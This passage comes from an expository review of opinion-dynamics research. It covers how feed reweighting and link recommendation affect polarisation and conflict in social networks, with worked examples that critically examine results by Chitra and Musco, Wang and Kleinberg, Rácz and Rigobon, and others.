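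Chitra and Musco use standard results on alternating minimisation to show that the process reaches a stationary point, where no small change to the opinions or the weights would lower the sum. The problem is convex in the opinions alone and in the weights alone but not in both together, so a different network within the budget might still give a lower sum.

Chitra and Musco also give an informal reason to expect polarisation to rise, based on the identity polarisation + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict = sᵀs. Since users minimise disagreement plus internal conflict, the two conclude that users must "maximize" polarisation plus disagreement. If users raise that total while the administrator lowers disagreement, polarisation should increase.

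The conclusion about users does not follow. The identity holds only at equilibrium, so it cannot show that polarisation plus disagreement is higher there than for any other set of opinions. In the network of four, the sum is 1.33 at equilibrium, but it would be 4 + 8 = 12 if everyone ignored their contacts and voiced their innate opinion.

The simulations do not depend on this step, and the argument is easy to repair. Compare only the moments when opinions have settled, once in each round. The identity holds at all of them, and it can be rearranged as

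conflict = sᵀs − (disagreement + internal conflict).

The sum in brackets never rises from one round to the next, so conflict never falls. If the administrator lowers disagreement, polarisation must therefore rise by at least as much. If disagreement rises instead, this argument does not determine how polarisation changes, although polarisation still rises in the network of four. When all members of each group share one innate opinion, conflict is a fixed multiple of the group gap, so the administrator can never narrow the gap.

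### The Twitter and Reddit experiments

To find out how large the effect might be, Chitra and Musco ran the process on two small networks that Abir De and colleagues had collected in 2014. The Twitter network has 548 users and 3,638 ties, which record interactions in the debate over the 2013 Delhi legislative assembly election. The Reddit network has 8,969 ties among 556 people who posted in the site's politics forum. Two people have a tie if they both posted in at least two other forums during the same period. A Reddit tie is a sign of shared interests, but the two people may never have read each other's posts. Chitra and Musco estimated users' innate opinions by running the model backwards from the sentiment of users' posts.

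In the preprint, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit with a budget of ε = 0.5. The introduction gives a rise of more than 40-fold when the administrator changes 40% of the tie weight, and a later passage gives about the same figure, "over 4000%". The slides give 30-fold for Twitter and 200-fold for Reddit but don't state the budget. In the workshop version, Chitra and Musco plot results for budgets up to 1, on scales that run to 120 for Twitter and 1,200 for Reddit. Because polarisation climbs steeply with the budget, a multiple is hard to interpret without its ε, and most of these figures are probably compatible.

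Chitra and Musco later published *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (2020) at a data-mining conference. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, restates the published model with the same two limits. It describes the increase as dramatic but does not say by what factor.

The multiples are so large partly because the starting values are tiny. All the figures are relative to polarisation before the administrator acts, but we can calculate an upper limit for that starting level. Polarisation cannot exceed its innate level, which is at most 556 for the 556 Reddit users, so if it grew 700-fold, it must have started below about 0.8. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the average opinion was then at most 0.04 on a scale 2 units wide. For Twitter, the same calculation gives a starting polarisation of at most about 9 and a typical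 distance of at most 0.13.

So in the model, the Reddit users began in almost complete agreement. Polarisation is also a sum of squares, which makes the increases look larger. A 700-fold rise in polarisation is a 26-fold rise in typical distance, and a 60-fold rise is about an 8-fold one. Those are still big changes, but a network that started with visibly divided opinions could not have produced such large multiples, even if its users had ended up just as far apart.

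### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco then asked whether such sensitivity is peculiar to these two networks. They analysed a stochastic block model with two groups of n people, innate opinions of 1 and −1, and tie probabilities of p within groups and q across them. Suppose that q is no larger than p, that people have at least one cross-group tie on average, and that they have somewhat more ties than that within their own group (the number has to grow slowly with n). Then for large n, with a probability of at least 97%, polarisation equals

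2n / (1 + 2nq)²

up to constant factors. Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus", because polarisation is low but rises quickly if the network loses cross-group ties, even at random.

The proof starts with the average network, in which every within-group pair has a tie of weight p and every cross-group pair a tie of weight q. By the two-group formula, everyone in that network is 1/(1 + 2nq) from the middle, which gives exactly this level of polarisation. Known results on random matrices then show that a random network behaves much like the average one.

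The next table applies this to two groups of 100 people. Its figures are exact if every person has the stated number of cross-group ties.

| Cross-group ties per person | Group gap | Polarisation | Disagreement | Budget ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.182 | 1.65 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 2.47 | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 4.08 | 24.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 8.00 | 32.0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 0.41 |
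| 0 | 2.000 | 200 | 0 | 0.51 |

The consensus is fragile in the sense that polarisation rises by half if everyone loses one of their five cross-group ties. In absolute terms, though, it is quite sturdy until the platform has removed nearly all contact between the groups. Losing that one tie widens the group gap only from 0.182 to 0.222, when the innate gap is 2. Even with a single cross-group tie each, people have opinions only a third as far apart as they would without influence. The gap reaches half its innate size only when cross-group contact falls to half a tie per person, a tenth of its starting level.

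The theorem is also less precise than the table because its constants are loose. When cross-group ties are much rarer than within-group ones, the proof places polarisation between n/(1 + 4nq)² and 3n/(1 + nq/2)². For n = 100, that range is 0.23 to 24 with five cross-group ties each, and 0.35 to 33 with four. The theorem establishes that polarisation falls roughly with the square of cross-group contact, but because these ranges overlap almost entirely, it does not establish that losing one tie in five must raise polarisation in a particular random network.

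The last column of the table gives the budget an administrator would need to reduce cross-group weight to the level in each row while spreading the freed weight evenly within the groups. It assumes that everyone also has 15 ties within their own group. At ε = 0.2, polarisation is about 2.4 times its starting value. At ε = 0.5, only 0.12 of a cross-group tie per person is left, the gap is 1.61 and polarisation is 78 times its starting value. That multiple is similar to the one for Twitter at the same budget, which suggests that the huge increases come from budgets large enough to separate the groups almost completely. Chitra and Musco describe the administrator's changes as small, which does not fit those budgets well. They also get smaller effects with smaller budgets. In the synthetic network that opens the preprint, changing 20% of the tie weight raises polarisation by 180%, and changing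 30% raises it by 260%.

The table may also explain an odd result from the experiments. The administrator was trying to reduce disagreement, but on Reddit it rose for every budget below about 0.7, while on Twitter it fell. *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* (Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla, 2023) gives the two-group formula for disagreement as qN²/(1 + qN)², where N is the whole population. Disagreement peaks at qN = 1, which for equal groups means half a cross-group tie per person. Cutting contact raises disagreement until contact falls to that level, because the remaining ties join people who differ more, and further cuts then lower it. Reddit users had 32 ties each on average and Twitter users 13, so the Reddit network probably needed larger cuts to pass the peak.

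### A penalty on concentrated changes

Chitra and Musco's remedy is to change what the administrator minimises, from disagreement alone to

disagreement + γ‖W‖²,

where γ sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Since each user's total weight is fixed, the penalty is smallest when that weight is spread evenly over many people. Chitra and Musco compare the effect to a Facebook feed that shows a random story from a random friend.

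With γ = 0.2, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% on either network, whatever the budget. Chitra and Musco present the rise in disagreement as a small loss for the administrator, but they measure it against the original network. On Twitter, an administrator without the penalty reduced disagreement, and the plotted scale runs down to −60%. A platform that profited from low disagreement would compare the result under the penalty with that reduction, and might find the loss large. On Reddit, it would have lost nothing at budgets below 0.7, because filtering by opinion had backfired there anyway.

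The penalty seems to work by outweighing the administrator's original aim of reducing disagreement. Near consensus, people on opposite sides hold such similar opinions that removing a tie between them hardly lowers disagreement. In the network of 200, the squared difference across a cross-group tie is only 0.033 at the start, so a penalty of γ = 0.2 affects the administrator's choices far more than the opinions do. With a budget near 1, the administrator would raise each person's cross-group weight from 5 to about 9.4, and the gap would narrow from 0.18 to 0.10. This is a reasonable way to protect users from a filter bubble, but it amounts to asking the platform to stop sorting people by opinion.

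### Feeds made of topics

Real feed algorithms rank posts rather than directly editing the weights of ties between users. In *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to earlier work, including a model by Federico Cinus and colleagues that reweights existing ties to reduce conflict while keeping each user's total weight constant. They argue that it is unclear how a platform would turn such changes into a timeline.

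Their own model keeps the follow network unchanged and adds a second network for the timeline. It uses two kinds of data that a platform could collect: the share of each user's timeline that each topic takes up, and the share of the posts shown on each topic that each author wrote. Multiplying the two and adding up over topics gives each author's share of each user's timeline. For example, if half of Ana's timeline is about politics and Ben wrote a tenth of the political posts shown, those posts make up 5% of her timeline. The model turns these shares into ties that run both ways, on the reasoning that authors also adapt to their audience, and scales them to add a chosen fraction, such as 10%, to the total tie weight. Opinions settle at z = (I + L + L_T)⁻¹s, where L_T is the Laplacian of the timeline network.

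The timeline in this model only adds ties, and under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with mutual ties, an extra tie never raises conflict. Any timeline therefore leaves conflict at or below the level of the follow network alone, so the model cannot produce the kind of filter bubble that Chitra and Musco describe. In the network administrator model, attention to one person comes at the expense of another, which is closer to how a person with limited time reads a feed. The timeline model is better suited to comparing one timeline with another.

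Zhou and colleagues use it to find the mix of topics that minimises conflict. The platform may change each topic's share of a user's timeline by up to a set amount, and because the problem is convex, their algorithm converges to the best mix. They tested it on two networks from X with measured opinions, and took the topic data from retweets. The larger network has 27,058 users. Before its release, the largest public dataset of this kind had fewer than 550 users. Researchers still use the small datasets. For example, *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) includes tests on a network labelled "Twitter-Chitra".

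With changes of up to 10 percentage points per topic and a timeline that added 10% to the tie weight, conflict fell by 6.6% on the larger network and 3.8% on the smaller one, which has 1,011 users. On 21 other networks with made-up opinions and topic data, it fell by 5.7% to 14.4%. These reductions are relative to the existing timeline. Conflict can fall without the gap between groups narrowing.

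The best mix contained more controversial topics, mostly political ones, and fewer neutral ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested the more intuitive policy of steering everyone towards uncontroversial topics, which reduced conflict by only 0.3% on the larger network. Showing users more of the topics whose leading authors oppose their views reduced it by 5.6%, nearly as much as the best mix. When the algorithm had to leave political topics alone, it reduced conflict by at most 2.3%. But if some people react to an opponent's views by moving away from them, the same timeline could push users further apart.

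## Theorems on adding recommended links

The network administrator can only move tie weight from one pair of people to another. Accepting a link recommendation adds a tie, and in most models the existing ties keep their full weight. This reverses the prediction about conflict. Wang and Kleinberg prove that under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, a new tie never raises conflict, whichever two people it connects.

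### The effect of one new tie

Suppose persons i and j form a tie of weight 1. Let b be the list with 1 for person i, −1 for person j and 0 for everyone else. Then

change in conflict = −(z_i − z_j)² / (1 + r), where r = bᵀ(I + L)⁻¹b.

Here z and L describe the network before the tie forms. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation* (Zhu, Bao and Zhang, 2021) gives the same formula with a short proof. When innate opinions average zero, conflict equals sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s. The new tie adds bbᵀ to L, and the Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating an inverse, gives the new inverse.

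The sign of the change also follows without algebra. Conflict equals sᵀs minus the smallest possible sum of disagreement and internal conflict. A new tie adds a nonnegative term to that sum, so the minimum cannot fall and conflict cannot rise.

The numerator is the squared difference between the two people's expressed opinions, so the tie changes nothing if they already agree. The quantity r is a kind of network distance. If person i has an innate opinion of 1, person j has −1 and everybody else has 0, then r is the difference between the opinions i and j express once opinions settle. It equals 2 if neither has any ties, and it is small if ties keep their opinions close together.

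Wang and Kleinberg interpret r by counting the ways to divide the network into trees (connected pieces without loops) and mark one person in each tree as its root. r is the number of arrangements in which i is a root and j is in a different tree, plus the number in which j is a root and i is in a different tree, divided by the total number of arrangements. With Ben tied to Ana and to Cal, there are eight arrangements. Ana is a root in a different tree from Cal in four of them, and the same is true of Cal with respect to Ana, so r = (4 + 4)/8 = 1. Ana and Cal express 0.75 and −0.25, so adding a tie between them lowers conflict by 1²/(1 + 1) = 0.5, from 1.17 to 0.67.

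The best tie therefore joins two people who are close in the network but far apart in opinion. Wang and Kleinberg find it a bit surprising that closeness helps, but closeness matters less than the difference of opinion. Since r lies between 0 and 2, network distance can change the effect by a factor of three at most, whereas a small difference of opinion can shrink it to almost nothing. In the network of 200 people with 15 ties each inside their group and five outside, r is about 0.1 for nearly every pair. A new cross-group tie there lowers conflict by 0.03, from a total of 18.2, and a new tie within a group has no effect.

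If a platform doesn't know anyone's opinions, or cares about many issues at once, it can treat innate opinions as independent random variables with variance σ². The expected change is then −σ²‖(I + L)⁻¹b‖²/(1 + r). The new numerator measures how differently i and j weight each person's innate opinion, so it is large when the two draw their views from different people.

Wang and Kleinberg illustrate this with a random network of two dense clusters of 100 people and two bridging groups of ten. New ties within a cluster reduced conflict much less than ties between the clusters. The most effective ties joined people in different clusters who both had contacts in the better-connected bridging group. Friend-of-friend recommendation could find such pairs but would probably rank them low, because two people in different clusters might share only one or two contacts through the bridging groups, compared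 with about 25 for two people in the same cluster.

### New ties that widen the gap

The theorem does not extend to polarisation alone or to the group gap, even when the new tie crosses between groups.

In an example with four people, Amir (innate opinion −1) and Ines (0.6) belong to one party, and Jon (−0.6) and Beth (1) belong to the other. The two members of each party have a tie of weight 1. Ines and Jon each lean towards the other party on this issue, so the parties are not opinion groups in the usual sense. Ines and Jon then accept a recommendation and form a tie.

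| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | −0.467 | −0.486 |
| Ines | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| Jon | −0.067 | −0.029 |
| Beth | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| Conflict | 1.013 | 1.006 |
| Polarisation | 0.444 | 0.473 |
| Gap between the parties | 0.40 | 0.457 |

Ines and Jon are their parties' dissenters. Before the tie, Ines pulls Amir towards the middle and Jon does the same to Beth. The tie draws the two dissenters closer together, so each moderates their own side less. Amir and Beth move outwards, and the parties' averages move apart. Conflict still falls slightly because disagreement drops by more than polarisation rises.

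The exact condition is easy to derive. For each person k, let y_k be the weight k gives to the average member of group 1 minus the weight k gives to the average member of group 2, counting indirect influence. Then

change in gap = −(z_i − z_j)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + r),

where the gap is group 1's average minus group 2's. The gap widens if the person with the higher opinion is the one who listens less to group 1. With the Jon–Beth party as group 1, Ines has the higher opinion of the two (0.067 against −0.067) but listens only to her own party.

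If every member of a group has the same innate opinion, this combination is impossible and a new tie never widens the gap. The gap can widen when innate opinions vary within a group, even if the groups are divided strictly into supporters and opponents. Suppose a firm supporter of some policy (innate opinion 1) has a tie with a lukewarm opponent (−0.1), while a lukewarm supporter (0.1) and a second lukewarm opponent (−0.1) have no ties. The connected opponent already expresses 0.27 because of the firm supporter's influence. If the lukewarm supporter forms a tie with this opponent, the lukewarm supporter's expressed opinion rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the gap between supporters and opponents grows from 0.28 to 0.33. Polarisation falls, so the two measures diverge here too.

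*Towards Consensus* (Rácz and Rigobon, 2022) derives the exact change in polarisation from adding weight to a tie, and shows that for most pairs of people, the added weight would raise polarisation under some set of innate opinions. This can happen with only three people. One of the paper's examples uses innate opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1. With these opinions, if the people at 0 and 1 have a tie and the people at 0 and 0.4 then form one, polarisation rises from 0.062 to 0.065, mainly because the new tie pulls the most moderate person away from the average.

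One exception is a tie between two people with exactly the same contacts, which always reduces polarisation unless they already agree. Jaccard similarity gives such pairs its highest score, so a recommender that uses it would suggest them first. But their tie changes nobody else's opinion. For example, Ben is the only contact of both Ana and Cal, and Ben expresses 0.50 both before and after they connect. The benefit of such ties is therefore likely to be small, as Rácz and Rigobon note.

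### Do accurate recommenders reduce conflict?

People tend to accept recommendations of others who are close to them in the network, and closeness also makes a tie better at reducing conflict. Wang and Kleinberg tested how far recommending ties that users will accept coincides with reducing conflict, using the same small Twitter and Reddit networks as Chitra and Musco. They removed 100 existing ties at random and mixed them with pairs who had no tie, using one to ten such pairs per removed tie. Each of 13 methods then divided a total weight of 100 among the pairs on this list according to its scores. Wang and Kleinberg added only the weight on removed ties back to the network, because the other pairs represented recommendations that users would reject. They repeated the procedure ten times.

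They scored each method by its "conflict awareness", which is the reduction in conflict it achieved divided by the largest reduction possible with the same total weight. Seven of the methods were classic scores such as common neighbours, the Katz index and Jaccard similarity, and five learned to predict ties from the network. The last was a conflict minimiser, which chose weights only to lower conflict, without using information about which pairs were likely to connect.

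On Reddit, the best neural method, a relational graph convolutional network, reached 0.95 in the easiest setting, with one false pair per removed tie. Jaccard similarity stayed mostly below 0.2. As the share of false pairs grew, most methods became worse at reducing conflict, though the graph neural methods declined slightly less. Some, but not all, of the more accurate methods reduced conflict more than the less accurate ones.

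The conflict minimiser recovered the fewest removed ties on both networks, so it was nearly useless as a recommender. Yet it usually had the highest conflict awareness, because the few real ties it found were very effective at reducing conflict. So the most relevant links and the links that most reduce conflict differ to some extent.

Wang and Kleinberg conclude that recommendations made for engagement may provoke less conflict than people have thought. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because under their theorem no recommendation could have raised conflict. Part of the link between accuracy and conflict reduction is also built into the test. A method loses any weight it puts on false pairs, so a more accurate method adds more ties, which reduces conflict. The score is also relative to the best choice of ties, so a method can get 0.95 on a network where even that choice would barely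 change anyone's opinion. The Reddit users were close to consensus from the start.

### Choosing ties to reduce conflict

Other researchers ask which ties a platform should recommend if it wants to bring people together. Musco and colleagues posed the most ambitious version of this question, which is how to design a whole network from scratch with a fixed total tie weight. Their gradient formula shows that adding a little weight to the tie between two people lowers conflict at the rate (z_i − z_j)², where z_i and z_j are their expressed opinions. If one tie joined people further apart in opinion than another, moving weight to the longer tie would therefore lower conflict. In the best network, all ties must span the same distance, and no unconnected pair can be further apart. On a single scale of opinion, every tie then joins someone at the top of the range of expressed opinions to someone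 at the bottom.

The networks that Musco and colleagues computed look different. With 100 artificial opinions, their solver put weight on all 4,950 pairs, and with the Twitter and Reddit data, it produced networks that looked nearly random. These networks cannot be exact optima, since three people with different opinions cannot all be equally far from one another. Many networks probably come so close to the minimum that the solver could have returned any of them. Random networks did almost as well in some of their tests.

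They also prove that a network with few ties can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. In the Twitter test, they cut about 120,000 ties to 3,455 with almost no loss. Starnini and colleagues describe sparse networks as optimal, which slightly overstates the result.

The paper reports a 60,000-fold reduction in conflict on Reddit, from a starting value of 138 to a minimum of 0.0022, but this is doubtful. The starting values for both Reddit and Twitter look as if they were calculated without subtracting the average opinion before squaring. If 556 people all held the opinion 0.5, that error would give a conflict of 139 when the true value is 0. The Twitter starting value, 199.84, is impossible because, on a scale from 0 to 1, conflict among 548 people cannot exceed 137, the value when half are at each extreme and nobody influences anyone else.

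A real platform cannot redesign its network, so Zhu and colleagues add only k ties from a list of candidates. Checking every combination would take too long. Their greedy algorithm computes (z_i − z_j)²/(1 + r) for each candidate, adds the tie with the largest value, updates the opinions and repeats. They prove that it achieves at least

(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

of the best possible reduction. Here α measures how much of its benefit a tie can lose once other ties are in place, and γ measures how far a set of ties can achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. For ties that never reinforce one another, γ would be 1. They show that γ is at least x and α at most 1 − x, where

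x = ((1 + λ₁)/(1 + λ_max))².

λ₁ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the original Laplacian, which is low if the network has a bottleneck. λ_max is the largest eigenvalue after adding all candidates, and it grows with the number of ties of the best-connected person.

Zhu and colleagues call this a constant-factor guarantee, but the factor depends on the network and can be very small. For the Twitter network, λ₁ is 0.44 and λ_max must be above 14, so the bounds guarantee less than 1% of the best reduction.

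In practice the algorithm does far better. On four networks of 34 to 516 people, Zhu and colleagues chose up to eight ties from 30 candidates, and the greedy choice was almost as good as the best choice, which they found by exhaustive search. On larger networks, the algorithm beat adding random ties or ties between well-connected people. A faster version, which approximates the formula, achieved about 99% of the slower one's reduction and handled a YouTube network of 1.1 million people in under two hours. However, Zhu and colleagues assigned innate opinions at random, so their networks had no opinion groups to bring together.

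### Choosing ties to reduce polarisation

Rácz and Rigobon object to conflict as a target because disagreement dominates it in dense networks, making up 91% of conflict in the network of 200, for instance. They minimise polarisation alone, which is harder because the problem is not convex and adding a tie can increase polarisation. Polarisation is still lowest when everybody has a tie of maximum weight with everybody else, so any increase from a new tie is undone by the time all ties reach that weight.

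The paper compares several rules for adding ties one at a time. The simplest connects the two people whose expressed opinions differ most. Another picks the tie with the steepest immediate effect on polarisation, and it did only slightly better. A further rule ignores opinions. It uses the eigenvector for λ₁ to find the network's weakest division, then connects people on opposite sides of it. This guards against the worst case because, for innate opinions of a given overall size, the highest possible polarisation is proportional to 1/(1 + λ₁)².

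The next table shows polarisation before and after adding one tie for every two people, so each person gains one new contact on average. Innate opinions run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Before | Random ties | Ties across the weakest division | Ties between the most opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Reddit | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |
| Political blogs | 36.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
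| Two-group block model | 3.53 | 2.58 | 1.81 | 1.77 |

The political blogs are the most informative case because the network is visibly divided. It consists of 1,222 blogs from around the 2004 US election, each with an innate opinion of 0 (conservative) or 1 (liberal). Because all blogs in a group have the same innate opinion, no added tie can widen the gap between the groups. Even adding ties at random cut polarisation by 40% while increasing the number of ties by less than 4%, because a large share of the unconnected pairs consisted of one liberal and one conservative blog. A friend-of-friend recommender would not choose among unconnected pairs at random, so this result is weak evidence about recommenders in use.

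In the block model, the rule that ignores opinions did nearly as well as the rule that uses them, because the network is most weakly connected between the groups that disagree. On Twitter, the weakest connections match the division of opinion less closely, and using opinions made a large difference. The first 50 ties added there under the best rules halved polarisation, and the next 50 roughly halved it again.

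### Will users accept an opponent?

These algorithms assume that everyone accepts the recommended tie. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016) weights each tie by the probability that the user accepts it. The paper uses retweet networks, where a tie runs from a user to someone that user has endorsed by retweeting. It has no model of opinion change and measures controversy with a random walk that starts on one side of a debate and follows retweets. The score is high if the walk mostly reaches the popular accounts of its own side and seldom those of the other.

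To find which ties lower the controversy score most, they analyse two separate camps, each with one leader whom everyone else in the camp retweets. In very large camps, the score is 0.92 if the random walk used to compute it continues with probability 0.85 at each step. The score falls to 0.51 if one leader retweets the other, and to 0.53 if a leader retweets an ordinary member of the other camp. It stays at 0.92 if an ordinary member retweets the opposing leader. Their algorithm therefore checks only ties between popular accounts on opposite sides, rather than every pair of users.

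Leaders are probably also the people least willing to endorse an opponent. So Garimella and colleagues multiply each tie's reduction in controversy by an estimated probability of acceptance and recommend those with the largest product. They give every user a score between −1 and 1 for their position between the two sides in the retweet network. A related paper, *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media* (2017), estimates this position from how many steps a random walk takes to reach each side's popular accounts, and applies the same idea to recommending content.

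The same weighting would change the choice of ties in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of acceptance falls linearly from 1 for people who agree to 0 for people at opposite ends of the scale. If we ignore differences in r, the expected reduction in conflict is then largest for people two-thirds of the scale apart. If a platform always suggested the most extreme opponents, users would reject nearly all its suggestions.

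### Added ties and fixed attention

The model's predictions of filter bubbles from reweighting and harmony from new links both follow from the rate (z_i − z_j)². The network administrator moves weight from ties between users whose opinions differ a lot to ties between users whose opinions differ little. Before users react, each unit of disagreement this removes is matched by a unit of extra conflict. A new tie only adds weight, so it does not increase conflict in this way.

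Users' discomfort still rises as conflict falls. But existing contacts keep their influence relative to one another, because a new tie reduces only the weight on a person's innate opinion. If people's total attention is fixed, a new contact reduces the attention they give existing ones, which changes the prediction.

The next table shows the group gap for the network of 200 people, with innate opinions of 1 and −1, after everyone accepts five recommendations. In the last column, each tie loses a fifth of its weight so that each person's total stays at 20. The figures hold if everyone receives the same mix of recommendations and nobody drops a tie.

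| New ties per person | Gap if total weight grows | Gap if total weight stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 5 within the group | 0.182 | 0.222 |
| 4 within, 1 across | 0.154 | 0.189 |
| 5 across | 0.095 | 0.118 |

If total weight grows, recommending only like-minded people leaves the gap unchanged, while including one cross-group tie among the five narrows it. If total weight is fixed, both sets of recommendations widen the gap, because new ties must cross between groups at least as often as existing ones to keep it from widening. In this network, a quarter of each person's ties are cross-group, so at least a quarter of the recommended ties must be too.

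## Simulations in which links and opinions change together

A recommender bases its suggestions on the network, which changes as people accept them. The theorems on added ties leave out this feedback and unfollowing, although people may well drop contacts they disagree with. Researchers study both with simulations that alternate between updating opinions and updating ties. Over hundreds of rounds, a small bias in either step can build up or fade.

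### Dropping opponents and adding friends of friends

In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Nikita Bhalla, Adam Lechowicz and Cameron Musco combine the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a changing network. Each round has three steps:

1. Opinions settle at z = (I + L)⁻¹s on the current network.
2. Users drop 10% of their ties. The chance of losing a tie is proportional to |z_i − z_j|, which represents confirmation bias, the tendency to avoid views that challenge one's own.
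3. The same number of new ties form, each between a random person and a random friend of one of their friends.

A random 5% of ties are permanent, like those to relatives or co-workers. Innate opinions are random numbers between −1 and 1. Bhalla and colleagues ran the model mainly on a random network of 1,000 people with about 50 ties each, and also on the Twitter network that Chitra and Musco used. As controls, they ran versions in which either the removals or the additions were random. They averaged five runs of each version.

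Polarisation rose a lot before levelling off with both confirmation bias and friend-of-friend links. It stayed essentially constant with friend-of-friend links and random removals, and rose very slowly with confirmation bias and random new ties. The slow rise surprised the researchers, who had expected confirmation bias to be enough on its own.

A short calculation suggests why separation takes both friend-of-friend links and users cutting cross-group ties. Take a large, sparse network with two equal groups, and let c be the share of ties that cross between them. A friend of a friend is in the other group if exactly one of the two steps crosses, which has probability 2c(1 − c). When half of all ties cross, this is 50%, the same as for a random stranger. Once users have cut the cross-group share to 5%, it falls to 9.5%, while the probability for a stranger stays at 50%. Random new ties therefore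 keep restoring the contact that users cut, while friend-of-friend ties restore less of it as c falls. But 2c(1 − c) is larger than c when c is between 0 and one half, so friend-of-friend links mix the groups slightly and can't start a separation on their own.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that replacing one tie with another raises conflict (polarisation plus disagreement) if the old tie spans a difference of opinion at least 1.3 times as large as the new one does. This fits the simulation, where users mostly drop ties that span large differences, but the result doesn't cover polarisation alone or the gap between groups.

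Without the permanent ties, the network splits into clusters of people with very similar innate opinions, who then express almost exactly those opinions. Polarisation rises close to its maximum, about 333 for 1,000 people with these innate opinions. The two-group formula, which closely matched the simulations, gives a starting level of only 0.13. If 5% of the ties are permanent, each person always keeps about 1.25 cross-group ties. By the same formula, polarisation can then reach at most about 27, and the group gap at most 29% of its innate size.

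The simulated networks matched Twitter's best when 25% of ties were permanent, judging by the share of connected triples that form closed triangles. In a network with Twitter's 14 ties per person, that leaves everyone with about 1.7 permanent cross-group ties, which would keep the gap fairly modest, below about a quarter of its innate size. The comparison covers only the network's structure, not its users' opinions, which were random numbers here too.

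Polarisation also hardly rose in a denser random network, where each of the 1,000 people had about 100 ties. A person with d contacts has roughly d² friends of friends. When d² is well above the population size n, nearly everyone is a friend of a friend, so the recommender picks almost at random. This effect begins when people have about √n contacts, which is 32 in a population of 1,000 but 10,000 on a platform with 100 million users. It therefore probably matters only for small communities.

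### Recommending people with many shared contacts

Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco treat all friends of friends alike. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, instead simulated a recommender that favours people with many shared contacts. This was enough to create communities in which opposing opinions could persist. They call these communities "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody in the model chooses contacts by opinion. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they add that current recommenders probably do suggest people who share many friends.

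Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend this model and spell out the link rule. In each round, everyone gains one recommended contact and drops an existing one at random. The probability of recommending a particular stranger is proportional to

(number of shared contacts)^η,

with a little noise so that people with no shared contacts also have a chance. If η = 0, the recommender picks at random. If η = 1, a stranger with four shared contacts is four times as likely to come up as a stranger with one, and if η = 3, 64 times as likely.

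Whether this preference separates groups depends on how steep it is. The next table gives approximate figures for a random version of the network of 200 people, in which a quarter of existing ties connect people in different groups.

| How the recommender picks | New ties that cross between groups |
|---|---|
| Any stranger (η = 0) | 53% |
| In proportion to shared contacts (η = 1) | 40% |
| Cube of shared contacts (η = 3) | 27% |
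| Fourth power (η = 4) | 22% |

If people drop ties at random, the network becomes more mixed under the first three rules and more separated under the last. Similarly, in simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, a recommender that relied mainly on shared contacts produced polarisation only when η was above 1. These results don't guarantee that real recommenders are harmless, because a platform that always shows the top few candidates in effect uses a very steep rule.

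### Opinions that reinforce each other

The opinion rule in this model differs from both DeGroot's and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

x_i(t+1) = 0.99x_i(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3x_j(t)) over i's contacts).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so even an extreme contact has limited influence. People have no innate opinion, and without contacts they would slowly drift to neutral (zero). But contacts who agree push each other away from neutral until the push balances the drift, at about 9.95 or −9.95. If the factor inside tanh were below 0.1, the push would be too weak and all opinions would fade to zero.

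Under random recommendation, the network stays connected and everyone ends up near the same extreme, so the gap between groups is zero. If the network splits, its parts can move to opposite extremes and end up almost 20 apart, even if their opinions differed only mildly at first. Mild differences cannot grow this way under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with mutual ties.

Dantas Franco and colleagues compared recommending people who share contacts with recommending people who hold similar opinions, averaging results over 50 runs per setting. Recommendations based on similar opinions split the network more easily, usually into two groups of about equal size. Strong reliance on shared contacts produced one large majority and many small communities with the opposite opinion.

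They report less polarisation in the second case, partly because they measure polarisation as the standard deviation of opinions, which is lower for groups of unequal size. If 90% of people are at one extreme and 10% at the other, the standard deviation is 60% of what an even split would give.

Mixing opinion similarity with shared contacts did better than using strong opinion similarity alone. When the preference for similar opinions was strong but had only 50% to 75% of the weight in the recommendation, and the preference for shared contacts was weak (η below about 0.4), both opinions survived in one connected network and were less extreme on average. The researchers credit shared contacts with holding the network together. I am cautious about this explanation because at η = 0.4 a stranger with four shared contacts is only 1.7 times as likely to be recommended as a stranger with one. The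 benefit may come mostly from recommendations that are nearly random.

All of this assumes that hearing someone's opinion draws a person towards it. Santos and colleagues also simulated populations in which contact with the other side draws some people towards it and pushes others away. In these populations, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* reports nearly the opposite result from a different model, in which members of two parties decide whether to adopt a new position. With the strength of affection for one's own party set at 0.7 and hostility to the other party at 0.5, about 90% of each party adopted the position when most ties were within parties. When most ties were across parties, one party largely adopted it and the other rejected it. Introducing people to their opponents can therefore narrow or widen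 the gap, depending on how common and how strong hostile reactions are.

### Searching nearby or everywhere

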